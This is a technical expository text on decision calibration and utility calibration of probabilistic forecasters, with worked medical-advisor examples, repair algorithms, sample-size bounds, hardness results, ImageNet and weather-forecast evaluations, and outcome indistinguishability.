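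The possible rules are simple too. A best response prefers action a to action a′ when Σⱼ fⱼ · (ℓ(j, a) − ℓ(j, a′)) is negative, which is true on one side of a flat boundary. A table with K actions thus cuts the space of forecasts into at most K pieces, and in each piece one of K linear scores is the highest. Any cut of this kind is the best response for some table. The error is therefore

K-action error = the largest value of Σₐ ‖Bₐ‖ over all such cuts into K pieces

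A user whose longest list of losses has length L misjudges the average loss by at most L times this error.

The length L can be large when there are many classes. If an action yields 1 for half of 1,000 classes and −1 for the other half, its list has length √1,000, or about 32. With a K-action error of 0.01, the computed gain can then be wrong by as much as 0.32. A contract should therefore account for the number of classes when setting the tolerance.

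### The medical advisor with two, three and four actions

Each of the hypothetical medical advisor's six forecasts is off by a Euclidean distance of 0.283. Three forecasts, (.5, .3, .2), (.2, .5, .3) and (.3, .2, .5), overstate A by 0.2 and understate B by 0.2, and the other three do the reverse. The six forecasts form a hexagon in forecast space, and the two kinds of error alternate around it.

Any straight cut through such a hexagon leaves the two kinds nearly balanced on each side. No cut gives a larger error than the drug user's. Of the three forecasts that lead to treatment, two overstate A and one understates it, so the average miss is (−0.067, +0.067, 0). For the other three, it is (+0.067, −0.067, 0). Each vector has length 0.094 and applies to half the cases, so the two-action error is 0.094.

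The drug user overestimates the gain by 0.067. This is less than this error permits, because not treating always yields 0 and so can't be misjudged. Suppose the alternative is instead a second drug with the opposite effects, yielding −1 for A and 1 for B. The best response has the same cut, but the user now computes an average gain of 0.20 and gets 0.067. The gap of 0.133 is the largest possible, since each drug's list of gains has length 1.414 and 1.414 × 0.094 = 0.133.

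With more actions, a user can separate errors that would otherwise cancel:

| Actions | One of the worst cuts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the drug user's | 0.094 |
| 3 | (.3, .2, .5) alone; (.5, .2, .3) with (.2, .3, .5); the other three together | 0.189 |
| 4 | the three forecasts that overstate A together; each of the others alone | 0.283 |

Four actions are enough to expose the whole canonical error. A certificate for two actions would therefore understate the risk to a clinic that chooses among four.

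The two-action test also detects the photo service's problem with "cat or dog". A straight cut separates pictures whose stated probability of an animal is above 0.75 from those below it, and this cut alone shows that the classifier's two-action error is at least 0.067. Gopalan and colleagues point out that two actions are enough to cover every set of classes at every threshold.

If the two-action error were exactly zero, the number of actions would not matter, because the Cramér–Wold theorem implies that an advisor with no bias on either side of any straight cut has canonical calibration. The saving comes entirely from allowing a small error. Suppose an advisor gives tens of thousands of forecasts, each badly wrong, with no pattern to the errors. Its canonical error is large, but the errors nearly cancel on each side of any straight cut, so a user with two actions computes almost the right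 loss.

### Repairing an advisor step by step

The test also shows how to correct an advisor that fails it. The algorithm from Zhao and colleagues finds the cut with the largest error on a labelled sample, then adds the average miss in each piece to every forecast in that piece. If this pushes a probability out of range, it moves the forecast to the nearest valid one. It repeats these steps until no cut has an error above the tolerance ε.

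If the first cut for the medical advisor is the drug user's, the step adds (−0.067, +0.067, 0) to the three forecasts that lead to treatment and (+0.067, −0.067, 0) to the others. This moves (.3, .2, .5) to (.233, .267, .5), so the user stops treating in those cases, and moves (.2, .3, .5) to (.267, .233, .5), so the user starts treating in those cases. Both changes help, raising the actual gain from 0.033 to 0.133 per case.

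The worst cut for the new forecasts separates (.433, .267, .3) and (.267, .233, .5), where the probability of A is still too low, from the other four. Another cut ties with it and leads to the same gains. The second step raises the probability of A by 0.2 on these two forecasts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other four. It changes the probability of B by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

| | At the start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
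|---|---|---|---|
| Computed gain of the drug user | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0.167 |
| Actual gain of the drug user | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| Two-action error | 0.094 | 0.189 | 0.126 |
| Average squared distance from the true frequencies | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

The first step doubles the two-action error and worsens the drug user's estimate, from 0.067 too high to 0.089 too low. A correction removes the bias for the cut it was based on, but it also moves forecasts across boundaries, which creates new pieces with their own biases. Only the squared distance is sure to fall at every step. Zhao and colleagues prove that it falls by at least ε²/K each time, so the algorithm must stop within about K/ε² steps, or about 800 for two actions and a tolerance of 0.05. Stopping early may leave some users worse informed than before, so the audit has to examine the final version, using labels that the repair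 did not use.

A decision-calibrated advisor can still give thousands of different forecasts, but each user can reduce them to a few. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a user replaces each forecast with the average of all forecasts that lead to the same action, the resulting forecasts have canonical calibration and the user's actions stay the same. After the second step above, the drug user would have two forecasts left, (.55, .05, .40) for the third of patients who get the drug and (.225, .475, .30) for the rest. Both match the true frequencies. A user with a different table would average different groups of forecasts and get a different small set.

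### How many labels the test needs

With N labels, the estimated K-action error is within about K^(3/2) · k/√N of the true value for every cut at once, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Estimating it to within ε therefore takes about K³k²/ε² labels. With 20 classes, three actions and ε = 0.1, this is roughly 1.1 million labels, far fewer than a direct check of canonical calibration would take.

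The upper bound on the number of labels needed grows with the square of the number of classes. For 1,000 classes and three actions, it is 2.7 billion, far more than any experiment has used. The bound holds for every possible population, so an actual advisor may need fewer labels.

### Skin lesions and ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues tested the repair in 2021 on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven categories. They trained a neural network to about 90% accuracy, recalibrated it on roughly 15% of the images and tested it on another 10%. To represent users, they generated 500 random cost tables, drawing every loss from a standard normal distribution. For each table, they measured the gap between computed and actual loss and divided it by the length of the table's longest list.

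With three actions, the repair converged in about five steps. It reduced the average gap and the largest gap among the 500 tables more than Dirichlet calibration did, an older method that refits the whole forecast. The actual losses fell only slightly, accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points, and squared error fell by 0.010. With five actions, the algorithm began to overfit after fewer steps.

They also used one table with a medical rationale, which assigns a high loss to leaving a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate loss to treating a benign one. Before the repair, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the loss it computed. Afterwards the two almost matched.

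The second test used ready-made image classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 40,000 labelled images for the repair and 10,000 for testing. The researchers varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. The repair still reduced the gap at 1,000 classes, but by less, and it needed more steps and overfitted more easily. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 classes, but with 1,000 it did far worse than the repair. Accuracy improved by 0.30 percentage points on average.

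These results are good evidence that the repair improves loss estimates for typical users. They are weaker evidence for the guarantee, which covers every table with K actions, because 500 random tables are unlikely to include the worst one. The samples were also much smaller than the theoretical sample-size bound. The skin-lesion repair used about 1,500 labels, while the bound for seven classes, three actions and ε = 0.1 is about 132,000.

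### What the promise of no regret covers

If an advisor has decision calibration for a family of loss tables, no user whose table is in the family would do better by using the best response for another table in it. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "no type regret". So if the provider recommends actions based on the losses that users report, users gain nothing by misreporting them. If the guarantee is approximate, a user can gain at most twice the error.

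The comparison leaves out every rule that isn't a best response for some table, and also rules that use information other than the forecast.

A weaker comparison uses only swap regret, which is how much the user could have gained by replacing one action with another every time they chose it. Swap regret is zero for a user who follows the original medical advisor when deciding whether to give the drug, even though other rules would do better. Patients who get the drug gain 0.067 on average, and those who don't would have lost 0.067 on average with it, so switching either group would have made things worse.

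*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) uses a version of decision calibration that rules out swap regret. For each action, the forecasts must be unbiased over the cases in which a user chooses it. The user can then correctly estimate what every action would have cost in those cases, including the actions not taken. If the family contains all tables with K actions, exact decision calibration already includes this condition, because every vector Bₐ must be zero. For narrower families, the condition can be stronger than the original definition.

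A different argument supports following the forecast even over rules outside the family. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) considers a cautious user who knows the forecasts and the guarantee but not the true frequencies, and who wants the rule that does best in the worst case the guarantee allows. The paper proves that, under decision calibration, this rule is the best response to the forecast.

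Decision calibration fixes the average gain from the best response, so that gain is the same in every case the guarantee allows. In one of those cases, all the forecasts are exactly right, and no other rule can do better than the best response. Any other rule's worst case is therefore no better than the gain from the best response.

After the second repair step, for example, the drug user's estimate is exact and the gain is 0.167. Also treating when the forecast is (.267, .533, .2) would raise the gain to 0.20, because A is actually the more common condition in those cases. But the user can't know this from the guarantee, and if that forecast were right, treating on it would reduce the gain to 0.122.

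The argument justifies trusting a decision-calibrated forecast when the user has no other information, but the user may still be able to learn a better rule from labelled cases. If the guarantee is weaker than decision calibration, the cautious rule is a best response to an altered forecast, which Kiyani and colleagues show how to compute. In their tests on two regression datasets, such a rule did better than the ordinary best response when the population changed in ways that the guarantee still allowed, and only slightly worse when the population did not change.

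### Finding the worst cut is hard

Both the test and the repair depend on finding the cut with the largest error. With three classes, a straight cut can divide 1,000 different forecasts in about 500,000 ways, few enough for an auditor to check them all quickly by computer. With ten classes, there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ ways, too many to check.

Gopalan and colleagues show that the search probably has no shortcut, even for two actions. They link it to a well-known problem, agnostic learning of halfspaces, in which a learner receives points labeled +1 or −1. Some straight cut through the points matches the labels clearly more often than chance, though not necessarily perfectly. The learner has to find a rule of any kind that also does better than chance.

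To turn this into an audit, Gopalan and colleagues treat each point x as a forecast over k classes and mix it with the first two classes:

forecast = x/3 + (1/3, 1/3, 0, …, 0)

They then draw the outcome from probabilities that differ from the stated ones. If the label is +1, the first class is more likely than stated by 1/3 and the second is less likely by 1/3. If the label is −1, the changes are reversed. All other classes keep their stated probabilities. A cut on which this advisor is biased therefore predicts the labels, so anyone who could find biased cuts quickly could also solve the learning problem quickly.

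A 2016 result by Daniely implies that, if a standard conjecture about random systems of logical equations is true, no algorithm can solve the learning problem in polynomial time, and so none can perform the audit in polynomial time either. The audit remains hard even when the advisor's error is a large constant, close to 1/3, and when the auditor may return much weaker evidence of bias than the worst cut would give. Extra labels don't help, because the auditor already has enough data and lacks only a fast way to search it.

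Zhao and colleagues used a heuristic to search for the worst case. They replaced the sharp boundaries with gradual ones, so that each forecast belongs partly to every piece, and then searched with gradient methods. If no gradual boundaries produce a large error, no sharp ones do either, but a gradient method can return boundaries whose error is far below the largest. Gopalan and colleagues object that the heuristic has no proof of correctness or speed, and that such a proof is unlikely to exist for the general problem.

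This makes a failed audit more informative than a passed one. If the search finds a biased cut and the bias persists on fresh labels, the advisor does not have decision calibration, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a biased cut. An auditor can make a pass more convincing by starting the search from many different cuts and adding the cuts of any known users. If the cost table is known, there is only one cut to check, so no search is needed.

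The hardness result applies to sharp boundaries, where a tiny change in the forecast can switch the action. Projected smooth calibration avoids it by letting the weight on each case change only gradually with the forecast. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) instead assumes that users choose each action with a probability that falls gradually as its computed loss rises. It also uses a weaker requirement, that computed and actual losses agree only for each user's own rule. For a fixed tolerance and a fixed degree of gradualness, the audit then takes time polynomial in the numbers of actions and classes.

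### When the outcome is a quantity

With a finite list of classes, the expected loss of an action is a weighted sum of the forecast probabilities. But when the advisor predicts only the average of a quantity, such as the return on an investment, that average may not determine the expected loss. An average return of zero can mean no change for certain, or an even chance of gaining or losing half the money. An investor who fears large losses would treat these cases differently, even though the forecast is the same.

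A common solution is to predict more features of the outcome. If the loss depends on the return and its square, the advisor can forecast the average of each, and the expected loss is again a weighted sum of the forecasts. But some families of losses need a huge or infinite number of features. Tang and colleagues give the example of utility functions whose slope changes at an unknown point, such as the level of consumption beyond which each extra unit is worth less to the user.

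Tang and colleagues prove that, for users who always take the best response, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of features. As in the proof for canonical calibration, an auditor can't tell a calibrated advisor from a biased one until a forecast repeats. Here there are m equally common forecasts, so a repeat takes about √m cases. A linear cut can separate any group of these forecasts from the rest, so some user's cut puts all the biased advisor's upward misses on one side.

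The number of labels needed no longer depends on the number of features if users respond gradually, which economists call quantal response. These users choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × computed loss), so when β is large they nearly always choose the action with the lowest computed loss. For such users, Tang and colleagues can detect an error of ε from about K²β⁴/ε² labels if the losses and features are bounded. Their repair takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁶ for the Zhao algorithm as they adapted it to finite samples.

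The gradual response adds up to (ln K + 1)/β to the limit on the user's regret. To keep this term below 0.05 with three actions, β must be about 42, which makes β⁴ about 3 million. The bound does not depend on the number of features, but it is practical only for users who accept a fair amount of randomness in their actions. The repair also relies on a separate procedure to find the biased cases, and Tang and colleagues do not prove that this procedure is fast.

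Lu and colleagues study a harder setting, in which forecasts come one at a time and an adversary may choose the outcomes. They cover any loss that changes at a limited rate with the outcome, and they convert their results into bounds on the number of labels. That number grows only polynomially as the tolerance shrinks when there is a single quantity to forecast, but it grows exponentially with the number of quantities when there are several.

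Some standard families of utility functions from economics need fewer labels. For functions with constant elasticity of substitution, which describe how readily one good can replace another, the number of labels is polynomial in the number of goods and the inverse of the tolerance. But it remains exponential in the number of goods for Leontief functions, where goods are useful only in fixed proportions. A provider whose users care about several quantities should therefore find out the form of those users' losses before promising decision calibration.

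## When the costs are known, or can be sampled

When a user states the actual payoffs, the auditor can compare the expected gain with the gain that occurs. This avoids the search for the worst cost table that the K-action guarantee requires.

Comparing the two averages is not enough. In the medical example, the drug user overestimates the gain by 0.067 per patient, but that figure averages over patients who did much worse than expected and others who did much better.

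### Utility calibration

In *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut start from a utility u(f, y). This is the payoff when the advisor gives forecast f, the user acts on it, and class y occurs. The user's rule for choosing an action is part of u, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Before the outcome is known, the user expects

v(f) = Σⱼ fⱼ · u(f, j)

The auditor then looks for the range of expected payoffs over which the actual payoffs deviate most:

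utility calibration error = the largest value of | E (u(f, y) − v(f)) · 1[v(f) is in I] | over all intervals I

This extends the cutoff calibration error from a probability to an expected payoff. For the drug user, the six equally common forecasts give four expected gains:

| Forecasts | Expected gain | Actual gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (.2, .5, .3), (.3, .5, .2), (.2, .3, .5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
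| (.3, .2, .5) | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| (.5, .3, .2) | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| (.5, .2, .3) | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

The differences sum to −0.4 over all patients, which gives an overall gap of −0.4/6 = −0.067. They sum to −0.8 over patients with expected gains from 0.1 to 0.2, which gives −0.8/6 = −0.133. No other range has a larger gap, so the utility calibration error is 0.133, twice the overall gap. The patients in this range, a third of the total, lose 0.25 on average, although the user expects them to gain 0.15.

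The error weights each gap by the share of cases in the range. A range with 1% of the patients can therefore add at most 0.02, however wrong the forecasts are there.

A forecast error matters only if it changes the expected payoff. If an advisor confuses two conditions with the same payoff, the user's estimate of that payoff is still right. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) applies the same idea to controllers that use forecasts to plan ahead. In its example, a controller steers a system toward a target despite random disturbances and is penalized for the squared distance from the target. It needs only the average disturbance and the average squared disturbance. Even errors in those two numbers don't matter if their effects on the chosen plan's expected utility cancel.

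### What a small error guarantees

Suppose the user follows the advice when v is at least t, and otherwise takes a sure payoff of t. Hegazy and colleagues prove that moving this threshold can raise the average payoff by at most twice the utility calibration error. In the drug example, not treating gives a sure payoff of 0. Treating only when the expected gain is at least 0.3 would raise the actual gain from 0.033 to 0.117. This improvement of 0.083 is well within the limit of 0.267.

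A second, weaker guarantee is that if the error is ε, v differs on average by at most √(8ε) + ε from some perfectly calibrated estimate of the payoff. To guarantee a difference below 0.1, ε would have to be about 0.001.

### Why one utility is cheap to check

Once the payoffs are fixed, each case comes down to two numbers, the expected payoff and the actual payoff. The number of classes no longer matters for sampling. With n labelled cases, the estimated error is within

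16/√n + 4√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

of the true error with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence this is about 20.9/√n, so a margin of 0.05 takes about 175,000 labels, whether the advisor has three classes or a thousand.

Actual sampling errors are far smaller than the proven margin, which is 0.66 at 1,000 labels. Suppose a perfectly calibrated advisor gave the same six forecasts as the medical advisor. By a normal approximation, its estimated error for the drug with 1,000 labels would exceed about 0.04 in one sample in twenty. The medical advisor's error of 0.133 would therefore be easy to distinguish from sampling error.

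The computation takes time proportional to n log n, the time needed to sort the cases, plus the time to evaluate the forecasts and payoffs. An auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the payoffs, the rule that turns a forecast into an action, and the largest acceptable error before looking at the audit labels. Scale the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1.

2. Draw labelled cases from those that reach the user, leaving out any that served to train or repair the advisor.

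3. For each case, find the action, the expected payoff v, and the payoff u that the action earned given the true class.

4. Sort the cases by v. Start a running total at 0 and add u − v for each case in turn. Where several cases have the same v, record the total only after the last of them, because no range can separate them.

5. Subtract the lowest recorded total from the highest, counting the initial 0, and divide by the number of cases. This is the estimated error. The worst range lies between the points where the total was highest and lowest.

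6. Add a margin for sampling error, either the proven one or an approximate one from resampling the labelled cases.

7. Report the worst range, the share of cases in it and the average gap there, along with the average actual payoff.

For one case of each medical forecast, the recorded totals are 0, 0, −0.4, −0.8 and −0.4. The highest minus the lowest is 0.8, and 0.8/6 ≈ 0.133.

The same procedure checks confidence calibration without bins if the utility is 1 when the top answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Hegazy and colleagues give an example in which the top probability is 0.45 in half of cases and 0.55 in the other half. The top answer is right 5% of the time at 0.45 and 95% of the time at 0.55. With three equal-width bins, both values fall in the middle bin and their errors cancel, so the binned ECE is 0, although the utility calibration error is 0.2.

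### Errors that cancel inside one utility

An advisor can state the correct expected payoff even when its probabilities are wrong. Suppose a drug has a payoff of 1 for a patient with a severe bacterial infection and 0 for any other patient. The advisor states that 50% of patients have a bacterial infection and that 40% of those cases are severe, which gives an expected payoff of 0.2. In fact 80% have a bacterial infection and 25% of those cases are severe, which also gives 0.2. Understating the infection rate lowers the advisor's estimate by 0.12, and overstating the share of severe cases raises it by the same amount.

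*Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* offers an audit for classes arranged in a tree like this one. The audit divides the difference between actual and expected utility into parts, one for each branching point, that sum exactly to the whole. It then reports the largest part over any range of expected utility. It ignores branching points that can't affect the utility. In a simulation with eight classes, repairing the overall utility error left errors at individual branching points, while repairing the errors at those points reduced both kinds.

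The user of this one drug loses nothing from the cancellation. The finer audit matters to a hospital that also isolates every patient with a bacterial infection, or to a developer who has to find the faulty part of the model.

### Finding the worst utility or checking one on request

A provider with many customers can audit a list of utilities together. The proven margin grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. For 1,000 utilities, it rises from 20.9/√n to 24.9/√n.

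Many families of utilities are infinite, however. Linear utilities assign a fixed payoff to each class, whatever the forecast, as when each disease has a fixed cost of care. Rank-based utilities depend on how high the forecast ranks the true class, as in a search engine that earns more when the right result is near the top. For such families, Hegazy and colleagues distinguish two tasks:

| Task | What the auditor must do | Feasibility |
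|---|---|---|
| Proactive measurement | find a utility whose error is close to the worst in the family | often intractable |
| Interactive measurement | estimate the error accurately for any utility that someone puts forward | feasible for linear and rank-based utilities |

Gopalan and colleagues' hardness results are the evidence against proactive measurement. For linear utilities this evidence is indirect, because the results are about closely related audits, some with gradual weights and some with sharp cuts.

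Interactive measurement needs a single labelled sample large enough to give accurate estimates for every utility in the family at once. With k classes and a tolerance of ε, this takes about k/ε² labels for linear or rank-based utilities, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 classes and a tolerance of 0.05, that is about 400,000 labels, compared with 400 for one utility by the same estimate.

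The accuracy holds for the whole family, so customers may choose their utilities after seeing earlier results. The provider can answer every request from the same audit sample, as long as it doesn't use that sample to change the advisor. The provider still can't promise in advance that every customer will get a good result.

### Sampling the possible users

Hegazy and colleagues suggest describing the spread of errors when the worst one is too hard to determine. The auditor draws many utilities at random from the family, estimates the error for each, and plots the share of utilities whose error is below each level. A curve further to the left means better calibration across the family. With 1,500 draws, sampling the utilities shifts any point on the curve by at most about 3.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Errors in the individual estimates add to this.

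The curve depends on how the auditor draws the utilities. For linear utilities, the paper draws evenly from all lists of payoffs whose largest entry in absolute value is 1 or −1. For the medical advisor, this gives an average error of 0.059, and only 19% of the draws have an error above 0.1. But a clinic that gave the drug to everyone would have payoffs of (1, −1, 0) and an error of 0.133, the largest possible. A provider should therefore draw utilities that resemble its customers' and include the utilities of any known customers.

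### Recalibration methods on ImageNet

Hegazy and colleagues compared recalibration methods on a Vision Transformer that classifies images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They fitted each method on 70% of the validation images, tested it on the other 30%, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Vector scaling adjusts each class's score separately. Their own method, patching, finds the utility and range with the largest error, shifts the forecasts in that range to reduce that error, and repeats.

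The last column is the largest utility calibration error over two kinds of utility: those that concern a single class, and "top-K" utilities, which equal 1 if the true class is among the K most likely.

| Method | Squared error | Confidence ECE | Classwise ECE | Utility calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.0945 | 0.000247 | 0.124 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.0138 | 0.000135 | 0.026 |
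| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.0317 | 0.000112 | 0.054 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.0212 | 0.000150 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.0346 | 0.000155 | 0.037 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.0111 | 0.000156 | 0.022 |

Dirichlet calibration had the lowest squared error, isotonic regression the lowest classwise ECE, and patching the lowest values in the other two columns. Patching had an advantage in the last column because it was designed to reduce that error. Patching did not help users who watch a single class. Their largest utility calibration error was 0.0029 before any recalibration and 0.0030 after patching.

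The researchers also drew 1,500 linear and 1,500 rank-based utilities. Vector scaling was the best method for the rank-based utilities and the worst for the linear ones, though still better than no recalibration. It could therefore be a poor choice for a hospital even if it works well for a search engine.

Recalibration can also harm the users it is meant to help. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, temperature scaling reduced one classifier's confidence ECE from 0.063 to 0.049 but raised its top-K error from 0.056 to 0.066. On ImageNet, Dirichlet calibration reduced a ResNet classifier's accuracy from 80.5% to 1.0%. An auditor who checked only the utility chosen for recalibration could miss harm to other users.

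### Weather forecasts scored by their costs

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) scored weather forecasts by stated costs. It compared IFS ENS, the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Each system produced 50 possible forecasts for each date in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. A simulated user averaged each action's cost over the 50 forecasts and chose the action with the lowest average.

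They found no published cost functions for such decisions, so they wrote their own for three tasks in Europe. In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect plants that die below a threshold between −4 and 4 °C. The heat task has the same structure, with thresholds from 30 to 38 °C. In the wind task, a power company chooses how much electricity to promise and pays a penalty for any shortfall. They varied the thresholds and penalties to represent users with different needs.

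The two systems scored similarly on standard measures of temperature prediction, but their costs differed. For frost 15 days ahead, choosing ArchesWeatherGen reduced costs by up to 15% at low thresholds and raised them by up to 11% at higher ones. For extreme heat 10 days ahead, it reduced costs by up to 9%. Differences in the wind task were small, perhaps because that decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds.

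Raeth and Ludwig also report a "cost gap" between expected and incurred costs. ArchesWeatherGen's gap was up to 19% smaller for frost at low thresholds and up to 15% larger at higher ones. For heat, it was up to 18% smaller. But they averaged the absolute gaps of individual forecasts so that errors could not cancel, which means the result does not measure calibration.

Suppose a grower leaves plants unprotected on nights with a 30% chance of frost, and frost costs 10. A correct forecast gives an expected cost of 3. The actual cost differs from this by 7 on frosty nights and by 3 on the others, so the average gap is 4.2. A forecast of 0% would have an average gap of only 3, so an overconfident forecast can score better on this measure than a correct one. ArchesWeatherGen's temperature forecasts were too narrowly spread, which may explain part of its smaller gaps.

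The incurred costs don't have this flaw, so they are better evidence that the ranking depends on the task. But the study checked each system against a different record of the actual weather, which could account for some of the difference. Utility calibration avoids the cost gap's flaw by averaging the signed differences within each range before taking the absolute value.

### Predictable payoffs can still be poor

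A low utility calibration error means that users get the payoff they expect, but that payoff may be small. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Perdomo and Recht's broader objection that, beyond a shared interpretation of the numbers, "calibration doesn't mean much". The paper replies that a calibrated forecaster leads to better decisions than a miscalibrated one that distinguishes cases equally well. Users who can predict the payoffs of several policies can also choose among them.

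Hegazy and colleagues reply that reliable estimates let users recognise a poor prospect, which is a good answer for a user with an alternative. Suppose a clinic could use another programme worth 0.05 per patient. The medical advisor's forecasts imply a value of 0.10, so the clinic would choose the advisor and get only 0.033.

The reply is weaker for a user who has to choose between treatments. Two patches can completely remove the drug user's utility calibration error. The first corrects the two forecasts with expected gains of 0.1 and 0.2, so the user stops treating those patients. The second raises the expected gain for the forecast (.5, .2, .3) from 0.3 to the true 0.7. After both patches, the user expects a gain of 0.117 per patient and gets exactly that, but could have gained 0.20.

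The missing 0.083 comes from patients with the forecasts (.3, .5, .2) and (.2, .3, .5), who would benefit from the drug but don't get it. Not treating always yields 0, as expected, so the audit detects no error for these patients.

An auditor can find these patients by also checking the drug's payoff over everyone, treated or not. This second audit shows an error of 0.133 over expected gains from −0.2 to −0.1, both before and after the patches. With more than two treatments, the auditor can check the difference in payoff between each pair. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* builds its utilities from such comparisons in a test on records of seriously ill hospital patients.

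Averages also leave out risk. Simeone describes a cautious user who wants the highest payoff reachable with a given probability, such as 95%. If the user has a fixed target payoff, the auditor can set utility to 1 when the action reaches the target and 0 when it doesn't. The audit then checks whether the user reaches the target as often as the forecasts imply.

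## When the user knows things the forecast leaves out

Suppose a hospital has two wards of equal size. An advisor gives every patient a 30% risk of a complication, and 30% of patients do have one, so the advisor is perfectly calibrated. But the risk is 50% on the first ward and 10% on the second. If a needless intervention has a loss of 0.4 and a missed complication a loss of 0.6, a nurse should intervene when the risk is above 40%. A nurse who follows the forecast never intervenes and loses 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 per patient. A nurse who intervened only on the first ward would lose 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 per patient there and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 per patient on the second, an average of 0.13.

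Calibration allows this regret because it prevents regret only relative to rules that use the forecast alone. The nurse also knows the ward, so a guarantee for the nurse has to cover rules that use both the forecast and the ward.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, proposed a general form for such guarantees. For each real case, an auditor draws a simulated outcome, using the forecast as its probability. A test is any procedure that takes a case and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. Write x for the recorded facts about the case, y for the real outcome and ỹ for the simulated one. The advisor passes test A with tolerance ε if

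| P(A(x, y) = 1) − P(A(x, ỹ) = 1) | ≤ ε

It satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a family of tests if it passes all of them.

The hospital's advisor passes a test that returns 1 for every complication, because 30% of both real and simulated outcomes are complications. It fails a test that returns 1 only for complications on the first ward, which make up 25% of real cases but 15% of simulated ones.

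For a yes-or-no event, every test amounts to a weighted average of the advisor's misses. Let w(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), the change in the test's result when the outcome changes from 0 to 1. The gap between real and simulated cases is then

E w(x)(y − p)

For the ward test, w is 1 on the first ward and 0 on the second, so the gap is ½ × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.10. The auditor can compute this without simulating any outcomes. If the test also receives the forecast, the weight may depend on p as well.

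Gopalan and Hu use this view to organise the many measures of calibration, which differ in the weights they allow:

| Weights allowed | Resulting guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any function of the forecast with values between −1 and 1 | Calibration, with the ECE as the largest gap |
| Functions of the forecast that also change gradually | Low smooth calibration error |
| 1 for forecasts in an interval, 0 for the rest | Low cutoff calibration error |
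| 1 for cases in a group, 0 for the rest | Multiaccuracy |
| 1 for cases in a group, times any such function of the forecast | Multicalibration |

With several classes, decision calibration fits the scheme too, through tests that compute the losses from best responses.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the possible tests with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. At the lowest level, the board receives only patients' files and outcomes. Passing such tests is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy, which requires the average forecast in each group to match the true frequency there:

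| E g(x)(y − p) | ≤ ε for every g in a stated collection

Here g can be any function of the case with values between −1 and 1, such as one that equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else.

At the second level, the board also receives the forecast for each patient. This corresponds to multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group:

P(y = 1 | p = v, x in g) = v for every group g and every stated value v

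An advisor can be calibrated overall and multiaccurate without being multicalibrated. Suppose these four combinations are equally common:

| Ward | Forecast | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| First | .2 | .3 |
| First | .6 | .5 |
| Second | .2 | .1 |
| Second | .6 | .7 |

Each forecast matches the actual risk on average over the two wards, and the average forecast on each ward, 40%, matches that ward's average risk. But on the first ward, the actual risk is 50% when the forecast is 60%.

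At the third level, the board can ask the program for forecasts on patients who are not in the sample, for example to see how it treats similar patients. At the fourth, the board can read the program's code.

The advisor can be a much smaller program at the first two levels than at the others. Dwork and colleagues build an advisor much as Zhao and colleagues repair one, by repeatedly finding a test that the current version fails and shifting the forecasts to reduce that gap. The process stops after about 1/ε² steps, each of which adds the failed test to the program. If each test is a circuit of size s, the final program has size about s/ε². But a test that queries the advisor q times contains up to q copies of the current version, so each step can multiply the size by about q. With ten queries per test, ε = 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, the size could grow by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰ over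 the 100 steps.

This growth is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues show that, if counting fully connected groups in a network is as hard as is usually assumed, there are sets of quick tests that can query the advisor and that only an advisor far slower than the tests can pass. Such a test can check the advisor's answers to hard cases against its answers to easier ones.

The paper concludes that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, should at least be able to query the program instead of seeing only its past forecasts. The proof shows that an auditor with limited computing power can find some failures only by querying. Because the proof relies on specially constructed outcomes, it does not show how often queries would reveal failures in a typical advisor.

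### One advisor for many losses

The nurse wants to do at least as well by following the forecast as by following a rule based on the ward. An omnipredictor guarantees this for many users at once. It is a single advisor that satisfies

E ℓ(y, b(p)) ≤ E ℓ(y, r(x)) + ε

for every loss function ℓ in a stated family and every rule r in a stated set. The rules here choose actions from the facts about a case, while b(p) is still the best response to the forecast.

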